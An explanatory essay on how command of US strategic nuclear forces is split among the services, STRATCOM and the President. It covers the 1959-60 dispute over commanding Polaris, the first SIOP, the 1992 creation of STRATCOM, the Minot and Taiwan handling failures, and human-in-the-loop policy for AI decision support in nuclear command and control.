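# Allocating control of AI-enabled strategic forces among services and commands

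## Who supplies, who commands and who can order a launch

Strategic forces are a country's long-range nuclear missiles, missile submarines and bombers, together with the warning and communications systems they depend on. In the United States, the Air Force and the Navy buy the weapons and train the crews. A joint headquarters, US Strategic Command, plans how to use the forces and directs them in operations. Only the President can order their use. Allocating control means deciding which body holds which of these powers. The question has come up again because the military also wants AI software to help with warning, planning and communications, and it is not obvious which body should control that software.

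### Supplying a force and commanding it

The American military separates administrative control of its forces from operational control. Administrative control is authority over a force's people, training, equipment and upkeep. The services (the Army, Navy, Air Force and so on) normally hold it, and it runs from the President and the Secretary of Defense through the civilian heads of the military departments to the service chiefs, then down to bases and units. Operational control is the authority to group units for a mission, give them tasks and set their objectives. By law, it runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the commander of a combatant command, without passing through the service chiefs.

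Under divided control, different organisations hold different powers over the same force. One set of superiors decides how a missile crew in Wyoming trains and what equipment it gets, and another decides what it does in a war.

A combatant command is a joint headquarters that directs forces from several services, either in one region of the world or for one function everywhere. The United States has eleven. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for what would be the twelfth, an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). He wants it to have "service-like authorities", which The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* explains as control over people, money and purchasing as well as operations. The target date is October 2027, but Congress had not approved the command as of October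 2026. US Special Operations Command already has similar powers. The division between supplying forces and commanding them is therefore a policy choice, and the Pentagon is prepared to give a command some of the services' supply role where it thinks they are too slow.

Combatant commands that draw on several services are also called unified commands. An older type, the specified command, had a broad mission but drew its forces from only one service. The best-known example was the Air Force's Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War while the Navy ran its own missile submarines. US law still allows specified commands, but none exists today.

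A combatant command has component commands under it. A service component organises, trains and equips the forces that one service contributes. A functional component runs one kind of operation, such as air strikes, from day to day. The same officer often commands both, which makes the difference less important.

### STRATCOM as it stands

US Strategic Command, or STRATCOM, is the combatant command responsible for nuclear operations. It has its headquarters at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, and Admiral Richard Correll has led it since December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on STRATCOM, written by the research staff that serves Congress, lists these missions:

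- strategic deterrence
- nuclear operations
- operating the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) enterprise, the network that carries warnings to leaders and orders to forces
- joint electromagnetic spectrum operations, which concern the use of radio, radar and similar signals in war
- global strike, meaning long-range attack with nuclear or conventional weapons
- assessing missile threats

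STRATCOM has 41,000 personnel. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) put the civilian share at 65%. Spending is a better guide than headcount to what STRATCOM controls, and the military departments generally pay for the forces it would use. For fiscal year 2026 Congress provided $593.8 million for STRATCOM's headquarters operations, through the Air Force's budget. The Congressional Budget Office expects US nuclear forces as a whole to cost $946 billion over ten years, or about $95 billion a year.

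Three officers lead STRATCOM's two functional components and three service components. The commander of Air Force Global Strike Command, which supplies the bombers and silo missiles, is also STRATCOM's joint force air component commander, headquartered at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. General S.L. Davis held the Global Strike post in August 2026, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center. The commander of US Fleet Forces Command in Norfolk, Virginia, leads both the naval service component and the joint maritime component. The third service component, the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, supplies some space and missile defence capabilities but no nuclear weapons. The Marine Corps has only a liaison element that advises the STRATCOM commander. The joint air and maritime components date from a restructuring plan that STRATCOM's commander signed in 2017, according to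 Air University.

The officer in the Norfolk post can hold several commands at once. The U.S. Navy's *US Fleet Forces Commander Designated as NAVSTRAT, JFMCC STRAT* (2019) records that the Fleet Forces commander took on both STRATCOM roles in February of that year. U.S. Strategic Command reports that Admiral Daryl Caudle assumed four commands in December 2021: Fleet Forces, the two STRATCOM components, and the naval component of Northern Command, which defends North America. Admiral Karl Thomas has held the Fleet Forces command since 1 December 2025, according to Seapower's *U.S. Fleet Forces Command Welcomes 44th Commander* (2025).

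The two chains separate below the Secretary of Defense and meet again much lower down in the Global Strike commander, who answers to the Air Force for whether the bombers are fit to fly and to STRATCOM for what they do. Congress evidently values this arrangement. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, it barred spending on an Air Force reorganisation that could have taken operational control of nuclear bombers away from Global Strike Command. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, suggested to a Congressional hearing that such a change could complicate his dealings with the Air Force over nuclear forces and NC3.

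### Three weapons followed through both chains

The division of labour is easiest to see by following particular weapons.

| | Silo missile (Minuteman III) | Submarine missile (Trident II) | Bomber (B-52 or B-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who buys it | Air Force | Navy | Air Force |
| Who trains the crews | Global Strike Command, through 20th Air Force | Fleet Forces Command and the Pacific Fleet | Global Strike Command, through 8th Air Force |
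| Who plans its nuclear use | STRATCOM | STRATCOM | STRATCOM |
| Who directs it day to day | STRATCOM's air component | STRATCOM's maritime component | STRATCOM's air component, or a regional command for conventional missions |
| Who orders nuclear use | The President | The President | The President |
| Who fires it | Crew in an underground control centre | Submarine's crew | Aircrew |

Air Force Global Strike Command (2026) has 400 Minuteman III missiles in three wings, headquartered in Wyoming, North Dakota and Montana. Its operations centre at Barksdale tracks 450 silos and 45 launch control centres, according to the command's *Joint Nuclear Operations Center*. Staff there monitor major maintenance, convoys carrying warheads and security in the missile fields, and they are the main link between the wings and STRATCOM's operations centre in Nebraska. So STRATCOM learns about the missile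 force largely from people the Air Force trains and pays.

Even within the Air Force, several organisations are involved in buying the next missile, the Sentinel. General Thomas Bussiere, who then led Global Strike Command, told senators in *FY26 Posture for Department of Defense Nuclear Forces* (2025) that the Pentagon had found an 81% rise in the programme's cost and that his command was rechecking every requirement for the weapon. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center worked with the command on delivering the system. STRATCOM also has a say, since its commander develops operational and planning requirements for nuclear forces and sits on the Nuclear Weapons Council, where the defence and energy departments coordinate their work on warheads. However, it does not control the budget for buying the missile. In March 2026 Admiral Correll warned Congress that further delay to Sentinel would harm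 the whole nuclear force, but the Air Force is responsible for preventing that delay.

**The submarine missile.** The Navy buys both the Trident II missiles and the submarines, and is building twelve Columbia-class boats to replace fourteen Ohio-class boats. The missile submarines based in Georgia belong administratively to Fleet Forces Command, and those based in Washington state belong to the Pacific Fleet. But the Fleet Forces commander is also STRATCOM's maritime component commander, and in that role oversees the employment of all naval strategic forces, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command. An admiral in Virginia therefore directs some submarines that the Pacific Fleet mans and maintains. As late as 2015, U.S. Strategic Command showed the Atlantic and Pacific boats as two separate task forces.

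Submerged submarines are hard to reach, so the Navy's E-6B aircraft relay orders to them. For now, the same aircraft can also launch the Air Force's silo missiles if the control centres on the ground cannot.

More commanders want the bomber than either of the other two weapons, because it also carries conventional bombs, which regional commanders need. Bussiere told the senators that Global Strike Command had carried out 33 bomber deployments in 2024, across several regional commands. One division of the Barksdale operations centre plans and assigns the tasks of the nuclear-capable aircraft, and another checks and transmits their mission data. The aircraft's readiness depends on the service's supply system. Bussiere reported that a severe shortage of parts was limiting flying hours and forcing crews to strip components from other aircraft. Administrative control therefore gives the service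 considerable power, since a STRATCOM commander can have full operational control of a bomber wing and still have too few aircraft that can fly.

Bombers also show the limits of operational control. A military commander can send them to other bases in a crisis, or put them in the air so that they survive an attack, but the crews cannot use a nuclear weapon without an order from the President.

U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM) writes the nuclear plans for all three. One directorate in its headquarters handles future plans, policy and strategy, and another coordinates the planning, employment and operation of strategic forces. A third analyses what future weapons and command systems STRATCOM needs and argues for them, because STRATCOM does not buy them itself.

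### What happens when a President gives the order

Launch authority is the power to order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the U.S. President holds this power alone, as commander in chief under the Constitution. It says the President may ask senior officers for advice but does not need their agreement or that of Congress, and that neither can overrule the order.

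If the warning network detects what looks like an attack, the President joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the most senior US officer) and other military leaders, who describe the attack and explain the options. A military aide who is always nearby carries a case, the "football", which reportedly includes a book of prepared war plans. The President can choose one of those plans or, if there is time, ask STRATCOM to prepare an alternative. To give the order, the President identifies himself to officers at the Pentagon with codes that are reportedly on a card he carries. The order then goes to the Pentagon and STRATCOM. STRATCOM's operations centre can send it on as coded messages to the missile silos, bombers and submarines (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*).

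The STRATCOM commander advises the President and then carries out the President's decision, but has no vote in it. When the Senate was considering General John Hyten for the job, he said that he would give advice and that the authority to order a launch would lie with the President. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs is further removed. General Mark Milley, who was Chairman in 2021, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. His role would be to help authenticate the order and make sure the President was fully informed.

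An officer could in principle refuse an illegal order to use nuclear weapons, though people disagree about how much this possibility matters. General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, has written that officers must obey orders that are legal and come from competent authority. To be legal, a nuclear order has to meet the tests of the laws of armed conflict, including necessity and proportionality. The Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality would more probably lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal. That seems reasonable, but it is a guess, since nobody has tested this system with a real order. A division of control should therefore not rely on an officer's refusal as a second safeguard.

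Sole authority has a rationale beyond speed. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, presents it partly as a safeguard against rogue commanders and against mistakes by crews in silos, submarines and bombers. It offers no protection against a President who decides badly, so some members of Congress have proposed limits, mostly on using nuclear weapons first. They accept that a President under nuclear attack would have no time to consult them, but argue that the President could take the time to ask if the United States had not yet come under nuclear attack. No such limit is law, and the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

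### NC3, AI decision support and the human in the loop

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, command posts and links through which leaders receive warning and send orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 cites estimates of 250 separate systems. NC3 must always get a presidential order through and never let a weapon go off by accident or without such an order, a requirement Cortino and Murphy sum up as "always/never."

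The Pentagon divides NC3 into five functions. Four of them, monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making and directing forces, mostly belong to the operational chain. The fifth, force management, covers the assignment, training, deployment and maintenance of nuclear forces, and much of that work belongs to the services. Software that helps "with NC3" could therefore support either the operational chain or the services that supply its forces.

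AI decision support is software that uses machine learning to sort data, assess events or propose options for a human decision-maker. Examples would include a program that ranks satellite detections by how closely they resemble a missile launch and one that drafts alternative strike plans for a STRATCOM planner. General Cotton said STRATCOM would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop.

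A human is in the loop when a system cannot act until a person takes a positive step, such as turning a key or approving a message. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Navy's Phalanx gun works the second way in its automatic mode, tracking and firing at incoming missiles unless a sailor intervenes.

US policy on nuclear weapons calls for a human in the loop, but its two main statements differ in which actions they cover. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review applied the rule to all actions critical to "informing and executing" a President's decision to start or stop nuclear use. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states Congress's policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a President's decision requires positive human actions. The act does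 not name the informing stage as the review does, though most AI decision support would work at that stage. The Trump administration told Congress in March 2026 that it would not conduct a formal posture review of its own.

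## Whether to put all forces under one command: the dispute of 1959 and 1960

The United States has had a single command for all its strategic nuclear forces only since 1992. The Air Force proposed one in 1959, as the Navy prepared to send its first Polaris missiles to sea, and the Navy successfully opposed it. The two services argued in writing for more than a year, and much of what they wrote is now public. Their exchange is the fullest argument on record about whether such forces should have one commander or several.

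### Separate plans for the same targets

During the 1950s Strategic Air Command (SAC) planned its own nuclear attack on the Soviet Union and its allies. So did the regional commanders in the Atlantic, Europe and the Pacific, whose forces included aircraft carriers with nuclear bombs. From the mid-1950s the commands' planners met once a year to compare target lists. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, found that the meetings of 1957 and 1958 did little to reduce the number of targets that two or three commands planned to hit, though the study gives no figure for the duplication. The planners exchanged only lists of targets that interested them, without establishing whether each commander meant to attack a target or could reach it in time. SAC also held complete weapons, while the other commanders planned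 around weapons that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the services and their chairman) had allocated to them on paper.

Wainstein and colleagues report that each exercise of the coordination system between 1958 and 1960 produced more than 200 time-over-target conflicts, in which two crews were due over the same area so close together that one crew's bomb could destroy the other's aircraft. Their history was requested by the Secretary of Defense and drew partly on the services' own histories, so the count may have come from SAC, the system's loudest critic. But the Navy disliked the system just as much. Its director of communications complained that ships had to report by radio so often that they gave away their positions.

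### The Air Force case

Polaris was a missile that a submarine could fire from underwater. The first boat carried 16 of them, each with a range of about 1,200 nautical miles. In December 1958 the Pentagon's civilian leaders asked the Joint Chiefs who should command the new force.

General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, answered that every strategic weapon should belong to one unified command, whichever service had developed and crewed it. An Air Force component would have the bombers and land-based missiles, and a Navy component would have the submarines. White argued that the attack had to achieve its effects as quickly as possible, which required one commander and very close coordination of targets.

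General Thomas Power, who led SAC, thought Polaris should go to SAC, perhaps with an admiral as his deputy. *History of the United States Strategic Command*, by STRATCOM historians Clark, Giroux and White (2004), quotes a letter in which he complained that the yearly meetings had encouraged other services to encroach on the Air Force's mission. Clearly he was partly protecting his own service's role. Power also wrote directly to the Secretary of Defense to ask for the submarines, but Air Force headquarters sent the letter back to him unopened.

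White's point about timing was sound for bombers. Some aircraft had to destroy air defences so that others could get through, some had to jam radar, and all had to avoid one another's explosions. This required a single plan, but it is much less clear that it required a single commander, because with the equipment of the day a general in Nebraska could have done little to redirect an attack once it had begun. When SAC began feeding data to an early IBM computer in 1957, its control centre's information about its own force was an hour and a half out of date on average, and six hours in extreme cases. The replacement system took more than six years to reach even a limited capability. Nuclear explosions could also black out SAC's long-range radio, and its transmitters were easy to destroy.

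General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and a former head of the Air Force, thought that commanders should plan atomic operations in advance for automatic execution and rely as little as possible on communications once they began. His view is a reason to agree on a common plan in peacetime. The Air Force also treated it as a reason for a common commander, which does not follow.

### The Navy case

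In July 1959, Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Navy's senior officer, explained his position to his fellow admirals in *CNO Personal No. 51* (Office of the Chief of Naval Operations, 1959). Missile submarines share their waters with surface ships, other American submarines and forces hunting enemy submarines. Burke argued that whoever controls those forces must also control the missile submarines, or the submarines and the other forces will get in each other's way.

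This argument was hard to answer in 1959 and still is. Clark and colleagues accept that the Navy had the experience to run the boats within its wider operations. They are more doubtful about Burke's further claim that the boats would return to ordinary submarine work after firing their missiles, since it implied that war would continue more or less normally after a nuclear exchange. The argument also covers only who moves the submarine, a limit Burke did not dwell on. One officer can move it while another decides what its missiles will hit.

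Burke also denied that Polaris created any new problem of timing. He argued that the submarines were hard to find, so they could wait before firing at fixed targets such as industry and centres of government, and that their missiles needed no radar jamming or rescue service. The technical evidence mostly supported him. The Joint Chiefs' intelligence staff rated the Soviet ability to counter the submarines lower than the Air Force did, and the Army, the Navy and eventually the chairman agreed with the intelligence staff. Polaris was also too inaccurate to destroy hardened military sites, so it was suited only to the fixed, soft targets Burke had in mind.

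But he had overlooked the bombers. Although Polaris could be launched without regard to the bombers' timetable, the bombers had to be scheduled around Polaris because one of its warheads could bring down an American aircraft nearby. The officers who wrote the first joint plan therefore required a safe distance in time or space between every type of aircraft and every type of weapon in use, according to the working rules that Blouin and Ingelido (1960) circulated in *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS*.

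Another argument was that the Joint Chiefs should control targeting, because targets determine how large a force the country needs, involve its allies and affect every commander. Burke thought the existing machinery needed only "a little oiling", which was not very convincing given that there were 200 timing conflicts per exercise. The Joint Chiefs' staff was also small. Congress had capped it at 400 officers in 1958, and it had no war-gaming capability of its own, according to Rearden's *Council of War* (2012).

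Burke's last argument of principle was that, to make retaliation certain, the country should not put all its striking power under one command with one line of control. The Marine Corps raised a similar concern about what would happen to a "monolithic" structure if its communications failed. Both were right about the equipment of 1959. SAC did not keep a command post in the air around the clock until February 1961, and the landlines it depended on were vulnerable. The airborne post reduced the danger, but a single headquarters still had to send its orders over radio links that an attack could disrupt.

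The dispute was also about money. The Air Force had recently recommended stopping at nine Polaris submarines, and Burke warned that SAC might recommend a similar limit if it got control of them. Money tends to get less attention than the arguments about strategy, but I suspect it mattered as much to the people involved. A commander who directs a force also has a say in how much of it the country buys, so a service that gives up operational control may later lose some of its budget.

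### Twining's questions and Gates's answer

The Joint Chiefs could not agree, and in May 1959 they sent the Secretary of Defense a split recommendation. Twining, who had been on medical leave, came back that summer and tried to break the problem into parts. Twining (1959), in *Memorandum From Twining to the JCS*, put 18 questions to his colleagues and told them that most needed no further elaborate study. They fell into three groups:

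- **Targets.** What should the national target list contain, which agency should write it and which should approve it?
- **The plan.** Does the country need a single integrated plan of attack? If so, who writes it and who reviews it? Does it need a unified strategic command now, or later? If there is no such command, do the plans for Polaris still have to fit together with SAC's?
- **Control of the forces.** Should regional commanders attack targets on the national list at the opening of a war, and should the existing coordination centres stay open?

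This list separates the plan from the command, so one can accept a single plan without accepting a single commander. According to Burr (2004), in *The Creation of SIOP-62*, the Army, the Navy and the Marine Corps at first opposed a single plan because they took it to imply a single operational authority. Burke reluctantly agreed to a single plan, on condition that the Joint Chiefs approved it and all the commanders took part in it. By June 1960 White had accepted that he would not get the submarines, and he asked instead for a "lesser solution", in which SAC's commander would control targeting and timing.

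Thomas Gates, by then Secretary of Defense, met the Joint Chiefs 15 times on the subject before taking it to President Eisenhower on 11 August 1960. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history describes the meeting as stormy. Burke said he supported an integrated plan that assigned tasks to commanders and left the details to them. Gates replied that the details were the whole point. Eisenhower agreed that the first strike needed rigid, detailed planning. But he liked the idea of a trial run until Twining told him that the Navy would sabotage anything announced as a trial.

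Gates issued his decision five days later. The draft he had sent to the White House in *Letter From Gates to Goodpaster* (Gates, 1960) rejects a unified strategic command as neither necessary nor desirable at that time. It makes SAC's commander the Director of Strategic Target Planning, with a deputy from another service and a staff drawn from all the services. This staff, which became the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, would write one National Strategic Target List and one Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, but would have no command authority. The commanders would keep their forces, but they would have to carry out the attacks the plan assigned them and could not plan any others against targets on the list.

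| Power | Navy proposal | Gates's decision | Air Force proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting targeting policy | Joint Chiefs | Joint Chiefs | Joint Chiefs |
| Writing the target list and plan | Joint Chiefs, working with the commanders | Joint planning staff under SAC's commander | SAC's commander |
| Approving the plan | Joint Chiefs | Joint Chiefs | Joint Chiefs |
| Commanding Polaris | Atlantic, European and Pacific commanders | Atlantic, European and Pacific commanders | One strategic command |

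The first Polaris submarine left on patrol in November 1960 under the Atlantic commander. Wainstein and colleagues judge that the Air Force had the more logical case and lost because the Navy was too powerful to overrule. That judgment seems too generous to the Air Force. Its evidence showed that separate planning was failing, and Gates's decision addressed that problem.

### How the planning staff handled dissent

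The new staff expected disagreements and set procedures for them, including dissents, in its Policy No. 1, dated the day before its policy committee first met. Under the main rule, already laid down in Gates's draft, the director would settle any disagreement with a commander about tactics or the use of forces so that work could continue. The director would then point it out to the Joint Chiefs when they reviewed the plan.

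Commanders also kept some authority over their forces. The planners could use only tactics that the commander concerned had accepted as reliable, and each command set the safe distances for its own aircraft. Once a bomber or ship had delivered its assigned weapons, it returned to its commander's control.

The weakness was that the director, Power, also headed SAC. When SAC and the Navy disagreed, Power decided, backed by a staff drawn mostly from SAC. The first staffing plan took 219 of its 269 people from SAC, 29 from the Navy and 10 from the Army. The Joint Chiefs had only a few weeks at the end of 1960 to review the plan that staff produced. They approved it in December, before most of the detailed objections arrived from the Army, the Navy and the regional commanders. According to Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, Power was unimpressed by the objections and meant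 to continue under the existing guidance. The dissent did eventually lead the Joint Chiefs to write new guidance, but only for the next plan.

The staff was based at SAC's headquarters partly because SAC had powerful computers. A Navy inquiry in October 1960 concluded that SAC used them for less than 5% of the targeting work and did the rest by hand. The Navy was not neutral, but its finding illustrates the risk that organisations competing to run the same AI planning tool may exaggerate what their software can do.

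### What the first joint plan fixed and what it made worse

The first plan, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961. It coordinated American strikes, which the yearly meetings had failed to do. Every force worked from a common reference hour, and planners gave each bomber and missile a timing sheet meant to keep American weapons from destroying one another. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, thought the plan was the best anyone could expect in the circumstances and should go into effect.

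Its scale also appalled him. Launched in full before a Soviet attack, SIOP-62 would have sent more than 3,200 weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. The forces on high alert alone would have sent 1,706 weapons against 725 targets. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also gives an estimate of 104 million Chinese dead. The plan's rules would have required three 80-kiloton weapons for a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had bombed with a single 22-kiloton weapon.

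These numbers had several causes. The policy called for a 90% chance of severe damage to the main military targets, and planners assigned several weapons to one target to make sure they met that requirement. They aimed for at least a 75% chance that the necessary weapons would arrive, and the average was 85%. They also counted only damage from blast, not from fire or radiation. Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, told the next Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, that lowering the required probability of damage from 90% to 70% would halve the force the country needed, and raising it to 99% would double it.

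SIOP-62 was also rigid. Its 16 options differed in how much warning time the forces had, and therefore in how many could launch, but they did not let a President choose a different kind of war. General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, asked whether the United States could leave China out if China was not fighting. Power reportedly said he hoped nobody would think of that, because it would ruin the plan.

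A unified command led by SAC would presumably have produced a very similar plan, because the preference for very large attacks predated the compromise. In 1958 a government study had assumed a weapon on every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people, and the Joint Chiefs themselves had approved the damage requirements. Rearden describes SIOP-62 as essentially SAC's previous war plans with the available Polaris submarines added.

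The compromise extended SAC's methods to forces that had not used them. The plan put Polaris into the opening attack, although it was the weapon best able to survive and wait. Eisenhower said that he would have held the submarines back for later strikes. He had asked for rigid planning in August, but by the end of the year he told his naval aide that the result frightened him. The people choosing how many weapons each target needed also had an incentive to choose too many, because they worked for the command that would receive the weapons. Admiral Roy Johnson, the staff's deputy director from 1961 to 1963, later said that overkill built up SAC's prestige and created a need for more forces and a larger budget.

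The rigidity could be partly corrected. Under pressure from McNamara, the Joint Chiefs issued new guidance, and the same planning staff produced SIOP-63, which took effect in August 1962 with five main attack options. Some of them avoided cities, and one variation used only SAC and Polaris. The plan was still enormous, with about 80 weapons assigned to greater Moscow. A single plan can include options other than an all-out attack, but whether it does depends on what the people who approve it ask for and whether they ask before the planners have finished.

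### Why a single command became acceptable in 1992

A task force advising President-elect Kennedy recommended a unified strategic command in 1960, and a panel appointed by President Nixon recommended one again in 1970. When the Pentagon reviewed its command structure in 1982 and 1983, the services again resisted the idea. They said that only planning needed centralising, and that the joint staff already handled it. By then, even the Air Force's case for a single command had become less urgent.

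Clark and colleagues identify a drawback of the arrangement. The planning staff was separate from decisions about what weapons to buy, and its members came to treat that separation as a matter of principle. So the officers who knew most about how the country would use its weapons had no formal part in deciding how many it needed, although their damage calculations implied an answer. A review of targeting in 1990 found that the United States had more strategic weapons than deterrence required.

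General George Lee Butler, SAC's last commander, recommended a new command for all the nuclear forces, and President George H. W. Bush announced it in September 1991. On 1 June 1992 the Pentagon shut down SAC and activated STRATCOM, with Butler in charge and the joint planning staff as its core, according to U.S. Strategic Command's *History*. (The present command dates formally from 2002, when a merger replaced the first one and kept its name.)

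Much of the Navy's objection had been to SAC, which no longer existed. Three of the five commanders of the first STRATCOM were admirals, which ended the fear that an Air Force general would always be in charge. Naval officers had also spent three decades helping to write a common plan without losing control of their submarines. The 1986 Goldwater-Nichols Act had weakened the services' hold over joint affairs, and because the arsenal was shrinking, they had less growth to fight over. Submarines still had to be coordinated with other ships, but a naval component inside the new command could do that.

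The new organisation did not, however, address Burke's warning about a single line of control. The warning had become less pressing because Burke had been worried about a Soviet surprise attack, and by June 1992 the Soviet Union had been gone for six months.

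## Judging the cost of split responsibility: US nuclear forces since 1992

In June 1992 the United States put all its strategic forces under one operational command. At the same time, the Air Force broke up Strategic Air Command (SAC), which had supplied most of them. It divided SAC's forces among other major commands, the large organisations through which it trains and equips its forces. Air Combat Command, mainly a fighter organisation, took the bombers, and Air Mobility Command took the refuelling tankers. The silo missiles spent a year in Air Combat Command and then moved to Air Force Space Command.

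Two serious handling failures followed in 2006 and 2007, and official investigators put much of the blame on this split. The facts are well established, but it is harder to show that the split caused the failures. The Air Force reunited the bombers and missiles in 2009, so later reviews provide a rough test of whether it did.

### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that its crew believed were unarmed. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads. The bomber carried twelve missiles on two pylons, or mounting racks, one under each wing.

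The mistake began with a change of plan, according to the *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. Maintenance staff at Minot decided to send a different pylon, whose missiles had components closer to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the internal work documents that crews used each day. The crew therefore fetched the pylon on the old list, and nobody had removed its warheads.

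Four groups in turn should have noticed the warheads. The crew that opened the storage building had to check every weapon inside first, which should have taken about 45 minutes. To save time, crews routinely hooked up the trailer before the check was finished. This time the crew did not check properly, and the towing crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew also failed to follow their own check procedures. An officer on the bomber inspected only one pylon, the one without nuclear warheads, according to Air and Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. At Barksdale the missiles sat on the ramp for nine hours until a crew came to unload them, followed the procedure and found the warheads.

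The Air Force had let several safeguards lapse. Minot had once marked unarmed missiles with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. Crews no longer signed for bomber weapons by serial number at each handover, though crews handling silo missile warheads still did. Some crew members told the board that they did not think "verify" meant a physical check.

The board blamed a loss of attention after SAC's breakup. None of the three commands that inherited SAC's forces had nuclear operations as its main concern. STRATCOM had no B-52s under its operational control. Eighth Air Force, the headquarters between the bomber bases and Air Combat Command, had lost its daily responsibility for B-52 operations, training and maintenance. So no headquarters above the bases concentrated on the bombers' nuclear work, which plausibly explains why bad habits lasted so long.

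However, the board found that the silo missile crews stayed tightly focused on the nuclear mission, even though their missiles had also moved to a command with other interests. Their immediate headquarters, 20th Air Force, had no other job. B-52 crews estimated that they spent only 5% to 20% of their time on nuclear work and the rest on conventional operations. Competing work seems to explain the difference between the two forces better than the split between commands does. The board considered putting all the Air Force's nuclear forces in one numbered air force, the level below a major command, but decided against it because such a large reorganisation could delay the repairs. It instead recommended giving STRATCOM's air component operational control of part of the B-52 force, with squadrons taking turns.

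### Missile parts sent to Taiwan

In October and November 2006 the US military sent Taiwan four forward sections from Minuteman III missiles instead of the helicopter batteries Taiwan had ordered. The military did not recover the sections until March 2008. That June, Defense Secretary Robert Gates appointed a task force under James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, to examine how the Pentagon managed its nuclear weapons.

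*Phase I* (2008), by the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, traces the causes of the shipment to the 1990s. A round of base closures in 1995 shut the Air Force's only central organisation for maintaining nuclear equipment, in San Antonio, and spread its work among six others. About 12,000 nuclear-related items, including these forward sections, went into the ordinary supply system and lost the special handling that had made them easier to track. Admiral Kirkland Donald, who investigated the shipment, found at least four organisations doing critical maintenance and purchasing work for nuclear equipment. He also thought the missile engineers had lost some of their technical authority because no major command clearly owned them.

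This incident makes a better case against divided responsibility than the Minot flight does. Even so, part of the trouble arose because the Air Force had merged nuclear parts with ordinary ones in a system built for efficiency. The system's staff had little reason to treat a missile section differently from a battery. The remedy was also fairly narrow. The Air Force took back distribution of the nuclear parts from the Defense Logistics Agency, which handles supplies for the whole military, and began tracking each part individually.

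### The Schlesinger report and the merger of 2009

The task force thought the central problem was that no single Air Force command was responsible for the whole nuclear mission. Space Command had the missiles, Air Combat Command had the bombers, and the two inspected their forces differently. The commander of 20th Air Force had added a yearly assessment to assure STRATCOM that the missiles were ready, but nobody had tested the bombers' nuclear role from start to finish for more than a decade. This was a serious drawback of the split because STRATCOM's war plans relied on those bombers.

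But the report also describes problems that a merger alone could not have solved. The Pentagon's main budget category for strategic forces fell by roughly 65% in real terms between 1990 and 2007. One bomber wing had only 67% of its authorised crew chiefs and could not fly about a fifth of its training flights. Airmen could volunteer for duty in Iraq or Afghanistan without telling their supervisors, and the Air Force did not replace them while they were away, often for a year. Navigators with nuclear experience were promoted less often than their colleagues. A general responsible only for nuclear forces might have fought harder for money and people, which is partly why the task force wanted one. But the task force warned that reorganisation would not be enough.

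The task force's second report covered the whole Defense Department. According to Air and Space Forces Magazine, it found "widespread fragmentation" in the defence secretary's own office. But Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* (2009) reported that the task force considered the Navy still a credible steward of its weapons. The Navy had barely changed its arrangements since the Cold War, and one office, Strategic Systems Programs, still looked after its submarine missiles. This is evidence for having a single owner, but missile submarine crews also have no conventional bombing to distract them, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

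The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticizes the task force's second report for moving from fixing problems to promoting nuclear weapons, and blames Gates's broad instructions for the shift. This criticism is a reason for caution about the task force's claims for deterrence, but it does not affect the evidence on inspections and staffing.

The Air Force's civilian head, Michael Wynne, and its chief of staff, General Michael Moseley, had already lost their jobs over the two incidents. Air and Space Forces Magazine reported that the first report's 33 recommendations heavily influenced the changes that followed. The task force wanted to turn Space Command into an Air Force Strategic Command with missiles, bombers and space forces. In August 2009, the Air Force instead established Global Strike Command, which took over the silo missiles and the nuclear-capable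 bombers but not the space forces.

### What reviewers found after the merger

Kristensen reported in *Defense Science Board* that the board, in its first review after the merger, found progress but also serious remaining problems and recommended fewer inspections.

A run of scandals followed. Missile launch officers cheated on exams, a general lost his post after drunken behaviour on a trip to Russia, and STRATCOM's deputy commander lost his over counterfeit gambling chips (MacDonald, 2014, *Independent Review of DOD's Nuclear Enterprise*). Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel then ordered two reviews, one internal and one independent.

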